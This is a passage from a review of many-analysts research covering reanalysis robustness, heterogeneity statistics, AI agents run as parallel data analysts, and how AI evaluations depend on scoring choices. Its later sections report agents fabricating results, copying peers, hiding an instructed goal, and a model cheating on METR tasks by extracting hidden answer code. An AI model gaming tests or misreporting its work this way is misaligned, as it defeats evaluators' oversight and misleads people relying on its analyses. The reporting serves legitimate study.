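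A band of ±0.05 is narrow. In a comparison of two equal groups, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 2/√N for N participants, so it drops to 0.05 only with about 1,600 participants. In most psychology experiments, a reanalysis could fall outside the band and still differ from the original by less than the original's standard error. The 43% of reanalyses that differed by more than 0.20 are harder to dismiss, because 0.20 is nearly half the median original effect of 0.43.

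Some of these gaps may come from converting results to Cohen's d, as may have happened with Team 10 in the soccer study. The organisers warn that the conversion's assumptions may not hold for every analysis, and they excluded values above 5 from their averages.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The mean effect fell from 0.73 in the original articles to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. The organisers suggest that the original authors leaned toward large effects, the reanalysts toward small ones, or both. Selection could produce the same pattern without any bias in the analysts, because SCORE had extracted claims that rested on a significant result. When results vary between analyses, the significant ones tend to have larger estimates. A new analyst would then find a smaller effect on average, even if the original authors had tried only one analysis.

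Because of this shift, the share of effect sizes within ±0.05 of the original (34%) is a poor measure of disagreement among the reanalysts. If five analysts all found an effect of 0.30 and the original study had reported 0.40, they would agree perfectly with one another, but all five would count as failures.

### Which claims held up

Experiments gave more consistent results than observational studies. According to *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 44% of reanalyses of experiments came within 0.05 of the original effect size, compared with 28% for observational data. Support was unanimous for nearly half of the claims from experiments and less than a third of those from observational studies. This makes sense because random assignment removes much of the need to adjust for background variables, the choice of which divided the soccer analysts.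 The comparison is exploratory, though, and the organisers ran no significance tests.

Academic field made less difference. The share of effect sizes within the narrow band was between 29% and 39% in economics, political science and psychology, the three fields with at least ten studies.

Reanalyses inside and outside the band had almost the same distribution of sample sizes. If sampling error had caused most of the gaps, they should have been smaller in large studies, whereas gaps caused by analysts' choices would persist however much data the analysts had.

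The analysts' self-rated statistical expertise also did not predict whether they would match the original, although few rated themselves as beginners. Other volunteers checked some of the analyses and rated their quality. Claims had unanimous support slightly more often among analyses rated medium quality than among those rated high quality. The organisers see this as agreeing with the finance study, but in the journal version they cite, the spread was clearly narrower among highly rated analyses.

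### Are the earlier projects worst cases?

The random sample shows roughly as much agreement on conclusions as the projects that organisers picked by hand. About 74% of its reanalyses supported the original claim. In the soccer study, 69% of teams found a significant effect, and in the brain-imaging study an average of 80% of teams agreed with the majority. These percentages measure slightly different things, but if the hand-picked projects had been extreme cases, the random sample should have shown much more agreement than they did.

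Some features of the project probably made its results look more robust than the literature as a whole. SCORE had tried to reproduce the original result by the published procedure for 91 of the 100 articles, and the organisers dropped any article for which this failed. They also had to leave out articles whose data nobody could obtain. Every reanalyst received the original article, because authors often mix theory with method, and removing the method might have made the claim unclear. An analyst who has read the original method may well follow it.

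Other features of the project could have added disagreement. The organisers point out that scientists have an incentive to say something new, which an analyst can't do by confirming a published result. The analysts also chose their own claims, and some may have picked one because they doubted it. The checks relied on written descriptions of each analysis and its results, so they could have missed coding mistakes. Because most claims had about five analysts, the project estimates the average level of agreement much better than the spread for any single claim.

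The project is therefore a fairly good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but the organisers did not calculate τ or H, so it is still unclear how the spread compares with sampling error.

### Populations, designs and analyses compared

Holzmeister and colleagues made that comparison for a different set of studies. They collected 86 estimates of the heterogeneity factor, H, from projects that varied one stage of research and held the others fixed. All the projects published their results regardless of outcome, so publication bias could not inflate the spread.

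| What varied | Estimates of H | Papers | Median H | Range of H | Median τ in Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 70 | 13 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 |
| Designs | 11 | 2 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analyses | 5 | 3 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | Not available |

(The median τ for populations comes from the 46 estimates that used Cohen's d.)

The population estimates come from Many Labs projects and Registered Replication Reports. H was exactly 1, meaning no detectable heterogeneity, for 19 of the 70 effects, and exceeded 2 for only four. Even the 1.08 figure may be slightly too high, because the usual method counts negative estimates of τ² as zero.

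The other two rows rest on much less evidence. Ten of the 11 design estimates come from the study by Landy and colleagues, who tested five questions twice each, so the row covers only six questions. The five estimates for analyses come from the soccer study, the two economics findings that seven researchers each reproduced, and a project on religion and well-being. Holzmeister and colleagues had to exclude several well-known projects, including the finance project, whose data were still under embargo, and the immigration project, whose teams had each submitted so many estimates that it was unclear which to use.

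H also depends on sample size, which differed between the rows. Sites in the first three Many Labs projects had roughly 100 to 170 participants per effect, while each design in the two design studies had about 400 to 580. With a τ of 0.06 for populations and 0.23 for designs, H would be about 1.06 and 1.65 if every team tested 130 people, and about 1.20 and 2.76 if every team tested 500. Results vary more across designs than across populations at either sample size, but part of the gap between 1.08 and 3.36 is due to the design studies' larger samples. Comparing τ is fairer, and it is almost four times as large for designs.

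### How two teams changed the soccer result

The soccer study has the highest H for analyses, 12.69, mostly because of two of its 29 teams, which reported extremely small standard errors. When Holzmeister and colleagues left out those two teams, H fell to 2.72.

The teams' estimates were not much closer together without these two. In an ordinary random-effects model, τ is 0.13 on the log odds ratio scale with all 29 teams and 0.107 without the two. The typical sampling error to which τ is compared changed much more. The published values of H and τ imply that it was about 0.010 with the two teams and 0.042 without them. The standard formula for a typical sampling variance gives precise estimates more weight, so a few tiny standard errors can pull the result close to zero.

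One of the two was presumably Team 4, which had ignored the repeated appearances of players and referees. That mistake made the team's result look far too precise and made the disagreement among all 29 teams look several times larger relative to chance.

With only five estimates, one correction can also move the median. If the soccer study's H is 2.72 instead of 12.69, the median for analyses falls from 4.08 to as low as 2.72, depending on the values for the other questions.

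### Why the three figures cannot be added

A typical study uses one population, one design and one analysis, so it might seem natural to combine the three medians into a total. H is a ratio of standard deviations, though, and only variances add. If the sampling error were the same throughout, the correct sum would be

H² = 1 + (1.08² − 1) + (3.36² − 1) + (4.08² − 1) = 27.1

which gives an H of 5.2. Holzmeister and colleagues advise against making even this calculation, because the figures come from different kinds of research.

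The population and design figures come from experiments, while the analysis figure comes from observational data. Analysts have fewer choices to make with experimental data, as the 100 reanalysed claims also suggest, so 4.08 is probably too high for a typical experiment. In observational research, design and analysis overlap, so the analysis figure already includes some design heterogeneity. Adding a separate amount for design would count that part twice.

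Published meta-analyses offer a rough check, because their studies differ in population, design and analysis. Holzmeister and colleagues cite two surveys of meta-analyses in *Psychological Bulletin* with median I² values of 71% and 74%, which correspond to H values of 1.86 and 1.96, far below 5.2. Published studies are often small, which keeps H low, and they suffer from selective reporting, so the comparison doesn't show that the separate figures are wrong. But it would be a mistake to multiply a typical study's standard error by five.

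The variances are more consistent with each other in units of Cohen's d. Combining a τ of 0.06 for populations with 0.23 for designs gives 0.24. Linden and Hönekopp's meta-analyses had an average τ of 0.33, so analysis, selective reporting and everything else could contribute a further 0.23. This comparison mixes medians with an average and covers different topics, so it is only a plausibility check.

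Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a cautious reader of their results would roughly double a study's standard error. Even the lowest values of H for designs and analyses, 1.92 and 1.72, are not far from 2. They do not recommend a fixed multiplier, because few studies are available and H may differ between fields.

### When estimates share their sampling error

Another problem with the figure for analyses is that teams sharing a dataset also share some of their sampling error, which the ordinary random-effects model does not account for.

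Suppose every estimate has a sampling variance of σ², and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ. On average, the variance of the estimates across teams is then

τ² + (1 − ρ)σ²

When the teams' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula gives τ² + σ². The ordinary model subtracts the whole sampling variance, which leaves τ². If all the teams share the same error, ρ is 1 and sampling error adds nothing to the spread, so nothing should be subtracted.

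For the five teams that reported 0.10 to 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10 each, the ordinary model gave a τ of 0.12. The correct τ is 0.14 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.16 if ρ is 1. The error can be much larger when the standard errors are large. If each is 0.20, the sampling variance is 0.040, which is more than the whole variance of the estimates, so the ordinary model gives a τ of zero. If ρ is 0.9, the correct τ is still about 0.14.

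Holzmeister and colleagues therefore describe their H values for analyses as lower bounds. The size of the underestimate depends on the correlation ρ, which varies between datasets and questions. In the finance study, ρ was low for market efficiency and for the clients' share of volume, so the ordinary model would have been fairly accurate for those two questions. ρ would presumably be much higher among analysts who fit similar regressions to nearly the same rows.

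The cleanest solution is to split a large dataset at random into separate parts and give each analyst one. The sampling errors would then be independent, and the ordinary model would apply. However, each analyst would have fewer cases and so a larger standard error. Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no project that had split its data this way.

### Two remedies for existing projects

Huntington-Klein and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the estimates by the average standard error. Holzmeister and colleagues converted this ratio to an approximate H by squaring it, adding one, and taking the square root. For their five questions, the ratio ranged from 1.48 to 3.98, and the median approximate H was 3.23.

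This method subtracts no sampling variance, which is right only if the teams share all their error, while the ordinary model subtracts all of it, which is right only if they share none. The true value should therefore lie between the two results when the teams' standard errors are similar.

The method that subtracts nothing gave the lower median, 3.23 compared with 4.08, because it divides by a plain average of the standard errors, which two tiny standard errors barely affect. Its result is close to the ordinary H for four of the five questions and much lower for the soccer study. But a team with a huge standard error can raise the plain average enough to make the other teams' disagreement seem small.

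Neither calculation gives ρ. To estimate it, the organisers have to rerun the analyses on new versions of the data. In a bootstrap, they create each version by drawing cases at random from the dataset, with replacement, until they have the original number of cases. They run every team's code on it, record the estimates, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. Estimates that rise and fall together across these versions share their sampling error.

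Holzmeister and colleagues propose a joint bootstrap, which also draws the analysis paths at random in each repetition. The standard deviation of the average estimate across repetitions then includes both sampling error and the differences between analysts, and allows for the correlation between them. Organisers can use it to test whether there is an effect on average across analyses. Holzmeister and colleagues also suggest a simpler test for projects with many analysts, which averages the teams' z-values (each estimate divided by its standard error).

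The joint bootstrap handles the dependence best, but it requires working code from every team. With 29 teams and a thousand versions of the data, it takes 29,000 runs, some of which involve slow Bayesian models.

### Single-dataset meta-analysis

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, offer a method that needs only the estimates and standard errors. They focus mainly on the average effect across teams, for which an ordinary meta-analysis gives far too small a standard error. If a thousand teams all ran the same regression on the same data, they would know no more about the effect than one team does, but an ordinary meta-analysis would treat their results as a thousand separate studies and produce a tiny confidence interval.

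If K teams have equal standard errors, the ordinary formula for the standard error of the average is √((σ² + τ²)/K), which shrinks toward zero as K grows. Bartoš and colleagues argue that only the part due to differences between analysts should shrink, so the formula should be

√(σ² + τ²/K)

They use an example with a standard error of 0.15 per team and a τ of 0.10. For several numbers of teams, the two formulas give:

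| Teams | Ordinary standard error of the average | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.157 |
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.151 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.150 |

However many teams take part, the corrected value never drops below 0.15, the uncertainty that comes from having one dataset.

To get this result, Bartoš and colleagues weight each team's likelihood, the function that measures how well a possible value of the effect fits the data. They raise each likelihood to the power of its weight, and the weights add up to one. When K teams have equal weights of 1/K, together they contribute as much information as one analysis. The user first fits an ordinary random-effects model to estimate τ, then fits it again with τ fixed at that estimate and each team's sampling variance multiplied by K.

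For the soccer study, the method gives an average odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.39. An ordinary meta-analysis gives 1.27, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.35, which is about half as wide on the log scale. The conclusion that dark-skinned players receive more red cards still holds after the correction.

In another example, the correction reverses the conclusion. The organisers of a project with 16 teams compared the risk of developing cardiovascular disease in people who had never married with the risk in people living with a partner. They reran the analysis with the sets of covariates the teams had chosen and obtained relative risks of 1.10 to 1.16. In an ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis, the data are about 120,000 times more likely if there is an association than if there is none. In the corrected version, they are about seven times more likely if there is none,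 and the average relative risk is 1.12, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.28.

### What the correction leaves uncorrected

The method corrects the standard error of the average but not the estimate of τ, which still comes from the ordinary model. Bartoš and colleagues write that this estimate "may still" be valid when teams share their data. But the formula with ρ shows that it will be too low unless the errors are independent, and Holzmeister and colleagues likewise describe it as a lower bound.

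The marital-status example shows the effect. The estimate of τ is zero, and Bartoš and colleagues report strong evidence of no heterogeneity. But the interval for the average implies a standard error of about 0.07 on the log scale, and independent estimates with errors of that size would typically lie much further apart than 1.10 and 1.16. This close agreement mainly indicates that the estimates share their error. The covariates seem to matter little here, but the estimate of τ would still have been zero if they had mattered somewhat more.

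The same problem affects the simulation that Bartoš and colleagues ran to test their method. They gave each simulated analyst the same dataset of 100 cases and added a random deviation with a true τ of 0.10. They did not examine how well the model recovered τ, since the corrected and ordinary methods use the same estimate. The analysts' results in that simulation have a variance of about 0.010, and the ordinary model subtracts a sampling variance of almost exactly that amount, so on average it would find almost no heterogeneity even though the analysts differ. When there are many analysts, the error hardly affects the standard error of the average, because τ² is divided by the number of analysts. But it is serious for anyone who wants to know how much the analysts disagree.

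Teams with implausibly small standard errors cause trouble here too. Multiplying every sampling variance by 29 makes little difference to Team 4, whose variance was almost zero, but greatly reduces the weight of an ordinary team. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, Team 4's share of the total weight rises from about 5% in the ordinary meta-analysis to about 20% in the corrected one, so the team that most clearly underestimated its uncertainty gains the most influence. This also explains why the corrected interval, 1.11 to 1.39, is narrower than Team 14's, 0.97 to 1.46. Bartoš and colleagues let users give poor analyses less weight, which would help here, but someone then has to judge which analyses are poor.

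They also limit the method to teams that share an estimand, because an average of answers to different questions has no clear meaning. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right about how differently the soccer teams read their question, the odds ratio of 1.24 is partly such an average, and τ includes differences between questions as well as methods. Bartoš and colleagues suggest looking for several separate peaks among the estimates as a sign that teams answered different questions, but such peaks would be hard to recognise with 29 teams and impossible with five.

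## AI agents as independent analysts

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) estimates that the human finance study took about 27 person-years of labour. Gao and Xiao ran a similar project with AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. An agent here is a language model connected to software tools that let it open a dataset, write and run code, look at the output and try again until it has a result to report.

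AI agents cost little to use, and they give a researcher more control than human teams, which differ in many ways at once. The researcher can change the model or one paragraph of the instructions, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the analysis hundreds of times.

### Steering the conclusion

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis. The first was the soccer dataset. The second came from a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, with the hypothesis that the tools make coding tasks take longer. The third came from a long-running survey of American voters, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely.

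The researchers fixed the estimand for each dataset. For the soccer dataset, it was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Each agent cleaned the data and chose the covariates, the statistical model and the method for standard errors. It then stated whether its analysis as a whole supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on four language models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two Qwen models.

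The agents worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one added that the hypothesis was probably false, and one added that it was probably true. Under the other two, agents were told to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis. In the stronger version, the agent was also told that supporting the hypothesis was its main goal and that it must not mention this in its report.

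An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code, to check that the analysis was valid and that the reported numbers came from real calculations. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the neutral, sceptical and confident instructions, and more than half under the two instructions to search.

Valid runs still disagreed, and in the voter survey their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Support for the hypothesis was lowest under the sceptical instructions and highest under the strongest search instructions, a gap of 34 percentage points for the survey and 66 for the programming trial. Filtering out the invalid runs narrowed such gaps but did not eliminate them.

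Most of the difference came from asking the agents to search. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made only a modest difference, much as prior beliefs predicted little in the human soccer study. The differences of 34 to 66 points therefore measure how far a determined analyst can push a conclusion, and analysts who are all trying to get the right answer should differ less. These are also differences in verdicts rather than estimates, and Bertran and colleagues do not report τ or H.

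### What fixing the estimand settles

Auspurg and Brüderl blamed much of the soccer teams' disagreement on a vague question. Bertran and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this problem by requiring every agent to report the same type of quantity for the same hypothesis. One agent could not look for the best predictors of red cards while another estimated discrimination.

An "adjusted" difference depends on what the analyst adjusts for. An agent that adjusts for position compares defenders with defenders, and one that also adjusts for club compares defenders at the same club. In the survey, agents had to decide how to construct some variables and which election years to combine. Two agents could therefore follow the estimand's wording exactly and still measure somewhat different things.

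The programming trial is a better test because random assignment removes most of the need for adjustment. The agents still differed in how they modelled multiple tasks by the same developer, how they handled recorded times of zero, and which covariates they included. The trial also had the largest gap in results between instructions, so a precise estimand and an experimental design did not prevent a deliberate search from changing the conclusion.

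Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own result. But human researchers given a detailed design in the second task of the economics project did not converge. The soccer file needs less preparation than that project's survey data, which may explain the difference, but agents may also follow written instructions more closely than people do. With only one team's specification, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

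### Six questions about an index fund

Gao and Xiao modelled their project on the human finance study. They gave 150 agents about seven billion records of trades and quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. 100 of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six features of the market.

| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Nonstandard error | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
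|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
| Quoted bid–ask spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized bid–ask spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

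(Nonstandard errors are in percentage points.)

The 95% for trading volume comes mostly from a difference in estimands. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be right because the price of a share rose. Within each group the estimates were almost identical, with an interquartile range of at most 0.25 points. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a count of significant results would have shown perfect agreement even though the agents disagreed about the direction of the trend.

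One way to measure market efficiency is the correlation between successive price changes, which is zero in a perfectly efficient market. If that correlation goes from 0.05 to −0.05, an agent using signed values records a fall, while one using absolute values records no change. This choice moved the median trend from −0.6% to +1.6% a year among agents that used such correlations, but it explained only 17% of the variance among all the agents.

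The nonstandard errors were between 0.6 and 15 times the median agent's standard error, and more than three times for four of the six questions. The corresponding ratios in the human study were about 0.8 to 2.7. The two projects used different markets and mostly different questions, so this comparison does not show that agents disagree more than people. The spread among the agents is still evidence against the idea that AI analysts would all settle on one best method.

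### Habits of a model

Much of the variation was between the two versions of Claude. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations between price changes, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long intervals. The distributions of estimates from Sonnet and Opus differed significantly for all six questions.

As a check, Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. The Codex and Claude medians were nearly the same for the quoted spread and volatility. For trading volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the nonstandard error was 1.7 points for Codex and 10.7 for Claude. A researcher who had used only Codex would have concluded that the trend in volume hardly depends on the analyst.

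All 150 Claude agents also fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. None averaged percentage changes from one period to the next, which more than half of the human finance teams had done. Gao and Xiao note that their instruction sheet may have steered the agents towards a trend line. The agents' shared choice was probably a good one, because averaging percentage changes produced many of the absurd estimates in the human study. But their agreement isn't evidence that the choice was good, since a shared mistake would have left their estimates just as close together.

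### Reviews and model papers

After the first round, two AI reviewers commented on each report and the agents revised their work. The nonstandard error changed by less than 11% for every question. The agents responded to the comments, and 42% switched to a different measure, but the changes had no common direction. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved toward the median and 36% away from it.

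The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the variance ratios used in the top-rated reports.

For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If about 90 agents were still counting dollars and 60 were counting shares when they read the model reports, these switches would have left roughly 97 counting shares and 53 counting dollars. Most agents would have changed their answer, and the typical estimate would have gone from a rise to a fall, but the group would have been about as divided as before. Gao and Xiao call the switching a near-random reshuffle with no analytical rationale.

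The human finance teams had also converged at this stage. The agents' behaviour shows that the procedure can produce convergence by imitation alone. It does not prove that people imitated too, since a request to "submit a revised version" may make a language model more likely than a human researcher to change something. Gao and Xiao also had no control group that revised without seeing the reports.

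### Comparing agents with people

The soccer data allow a more direct comparison. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had a Codex agent analyse the data 100 times and rate its answer each time from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Three data scientists rated the 29 human reports on the same scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Scores were above 50 for 86% of the agent analyses and 76% of the human reports.

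With only 29 human reports, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The distributions differ more clearly in shape. The agents' scores clustered tightly around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread fairly evenly and varied more overall.

The comparison was, if anything, tilted towards finding more variation among the agents. Rewolinski and colleagues had altered every agent's input, for example by adding irrelevant columns, scrambling the column names, or opening with a strong opinion about the answer. The human teams faced no such obstacles, and averaging three raters smooths out some of the noise in their scores. Even so, the agents varied less. (One difference remains, which is that the agents rated their own conclusions while outsiders rated the human ones.)

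Other evidence is mixed. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that agents capture much of the variation in analysis among human researchers. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower set of methods than people do, and they cite a working paper by Huang, Menkveld and Yu in which 158 runs of a GPT model concentrated on a few analysis paths. These findings are compatible if agents use most of the common methods but few of the rare ones. Missing the rare methods could still narrow the spread of results, because a few unusual analyses produced the most extreme results in the human projects.

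### Choices that a fixed list misses

To trace disagreement to its causes, researchers usually sort each analyst's decisions into categories. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of categories for each dataset. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) found that 33% of the 1,120 decisions recorded for 207 of the soccer analyses did not fit any category.

Balaji and colleagues instead built a list from the code. Their system uses language models to extract each decision from a script and groups decisions about the same question. They applied it to 204 of the agent analyses and to scripts from 19 of the human soccer teams, and found 317 decision points. Of the most frequently used ones, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed list. A list built from the written reports would also have been incomplete, because the AI reports mentioned only about 64% of the decisions in the code and the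 human reports about 53%.

The figure of 317 decision points is unstable. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, they got between 281 and 317. But all 40 of the common decision points, those that more than ten analyses had reached, appeared again in a complete second run.

How the agents calculated standard errors influenced their verdicts more than any other decision. The agents' choices explained 29% of the variance in their verdicts in analyses held out from the fit, but only 8% of the variance in the estimated odds ratio (on a log scale). Standard errors had also contributed to disagreement among the verdicts of the human teams that analyzed the soccer data.

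It is less clear whether agents and people face the same set of choices. Adding the human scripts changed the groupings only slightly, which Balaji and colleagues consider promising. But the groupings changed more between repeated runs on identical input, and 19 scripts among 223 could hardly have changed them much.

Gao and Xiao found that leaving out one analytic choice can change how robust a published result looks. In the second part of their project, AI agents listed the defensible ways to analyse ten published management papers, and other agents checked and ran those analyses. Gao and Xiao then repeated the process with another company's model. For one paper, agents using the first model required every analysis to control for a trend that had begun before the event under study, and the published conclusion held in 10% of the analyses. Agents using the second model never proposed that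 control, and the conclusion held in 46%. In every case they observed, leaving out a choice made the published result look more robust, although they note that it could also make a result look less robust.

### Invalid runs and remembered results

Some of the spread among agents comes from mistakes that a competent person would rarely make. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents invented their results. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled each column of their datasets, which removed any real relationship, and some agents still answered yes. One of them reported p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which indicate no evidence of an effect, but gave the hypothesis a score of 80. Others tried several tests and based their answer on the most favourable one.

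An audit can remove many such runs, but the remaining spread then depends on the auditor's standards. It also depends on technical settings. Bertran and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to a value meant to add variety. When Gao and Xiao first ran agents without isolating them from one another, some found and copied other agents' results, which would make independent analysts look more alike than they are.

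Another problem is that a model may have seen a study's results in training. This is a particular risk with the soccer data, because the dataset, the 29 teams' methods and the conclusion are all public. In the pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the file. However, recall is unlikely to explain most of the yes answers in Rewolinski and colleagues' experiment. A memorised conclusion would not depend on the data, but the average score fell from 64 to 23 when they shuffled the soccer data.

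Remembered methods are harder to rule out. An agent that has learned the published list of covariates might choose among them much as the human teams did. The agents' spread would then resemble the human spread because the agents had copied it. This risk is lower for Bertran and colleagues' other two datasets, but no human many-analysts study exists for either.

### Many copies of one model

The results of one model's runs vary around that model's habits, and the habits themselves may differ from those of other models. Let τ_m be the standard deviation between models and τ_r the standard deviation between runs of one model. If a researcher averages *n* runs of one model, the average will typically differ from the average over all models by

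√(τ_m² + τ_r²/n)

More runs of one model shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.10, a single run is typically off by 0.14 and the average of 100 runs by 0.10. Spreading the same 100 runs evenly over ten models would reduce this to 0.03 if the models' errors were unrelated. That assumption is optimistic because developers train the models on much of the same text. The spread between runs of one model estimates τ_r but gives no information about τ_m.

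Asking a model how much its answer might vary is a poor substitute for trying other models or even repeating the run. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent predict how often a repeat of an analysis would give a more positive answer. On the real data, its predictions correlated at only 0.34 with the observed frequencies.

The same problem affects organizations that use an AI model to score another model's answers or to analyse the results. If two organizations use the same model as a judge and it is too lenient, both scores will be too high by a similar amount, and the organizations will appear to confirm each other. If they use different judges, part of the gap between their scores may come from the judges.

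In Bertran and colleagues' study, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of Sonnet 4.5's runs and between 19% and 29% of each other model's runs. It is hard to tell from within the study whether Sonnet did better work or the auditor overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself. A second auditor from another company, or a human check of a random sample of runs, could help separate the two explanations.

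The findings can depend heavily on which model reads the results. When Balaji and colleagues switched from one Claude model to another, the share of decisions that appeared in the code but not in the report roughly doubled. In Gao and Xiao's review of ten papers, the two companies' models gave the same overall verdict on six. For one of the other four, the models selected different significance tests as suitable for the study. The published conclusion held in none of the analyses under one model's reading and in 38% under the other's.

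## Organizations that evaluated the same AI model

An organization that evaluates an AI model decides which tasks to set and under what conditions, and then how to turn the records of the model's attempts into a score. Two organizations that test the same model can therefore differ in experimental design, like the teams that devised their own psychology experiments, and in analysis, like the teams that shared a dataset. They also have to choose a *harness*, the software that presents tasks to the model, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers.

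| Choice | How two evaluators might differ |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Subject, length, public or private |
| Model version and settings | With or without safety filters; how much the model reasons before answering |
| Harness | Whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning from step to step |
| Prompts and tools | Worked examples; permission to run code |
| Attempts | One try per task or ten; the average or the best |
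| Scoring | Automatic matching, human graders, or another AI model as judge |
| Exclusions | Whether to count attempts that crashed or in which the model cheated |
| Statistical model | How to combine results from many tasks and calculate uncertainty |
| Verdict | What score counts as dangerous |

Most of the direct evidence on these choices comes from single organizations that varied their own choices, much as in a multiverse analysis, so it doesn't show how often other organizations would choose differently.

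### One set of runs, three results

The nonprofit METR tests how long a task an AI agent can complete, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's suite of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

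| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR calculated the first two intervals from the same runs, so their overlap doesn't mean that chance could explain the difference between the two figures.

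The three rules also correspond to different estimands. The horizon measures what the model can do without cheating if cheating counts as failure, and what it can get a passing grade for by any means if cheating counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating may skew the estimate, because the remaining attempts may be the ones where an honest solution was easier to find. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

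METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model does not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. An evaluator that had only the time horizon might have concluded otherwise.

The model might also have cheated more or less often in another organization's evaluation. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

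### The curve behind a time horizon

Even without cheating, the horizon depends on how the analyst summarises the results. METR usually has each agent attempt each task eight times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

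In a post on these modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with 11 other curves and fitting methods. The estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

The usual curve predicts that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

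The choice of tasks matters as much as the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an evaluator could reasonably exclude them in case a model has seen them in training. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

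The human completion times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise lowers the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. Applying the correction to the private tasks alone gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

Most of these alternatives shorten the 50% horizon, so if other organizations reanalysed the same results, their estimates would probably fall mostly below 12 hours instead of scattering evenly around it. METR's published confidence intervals contain most of the alternatives and often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

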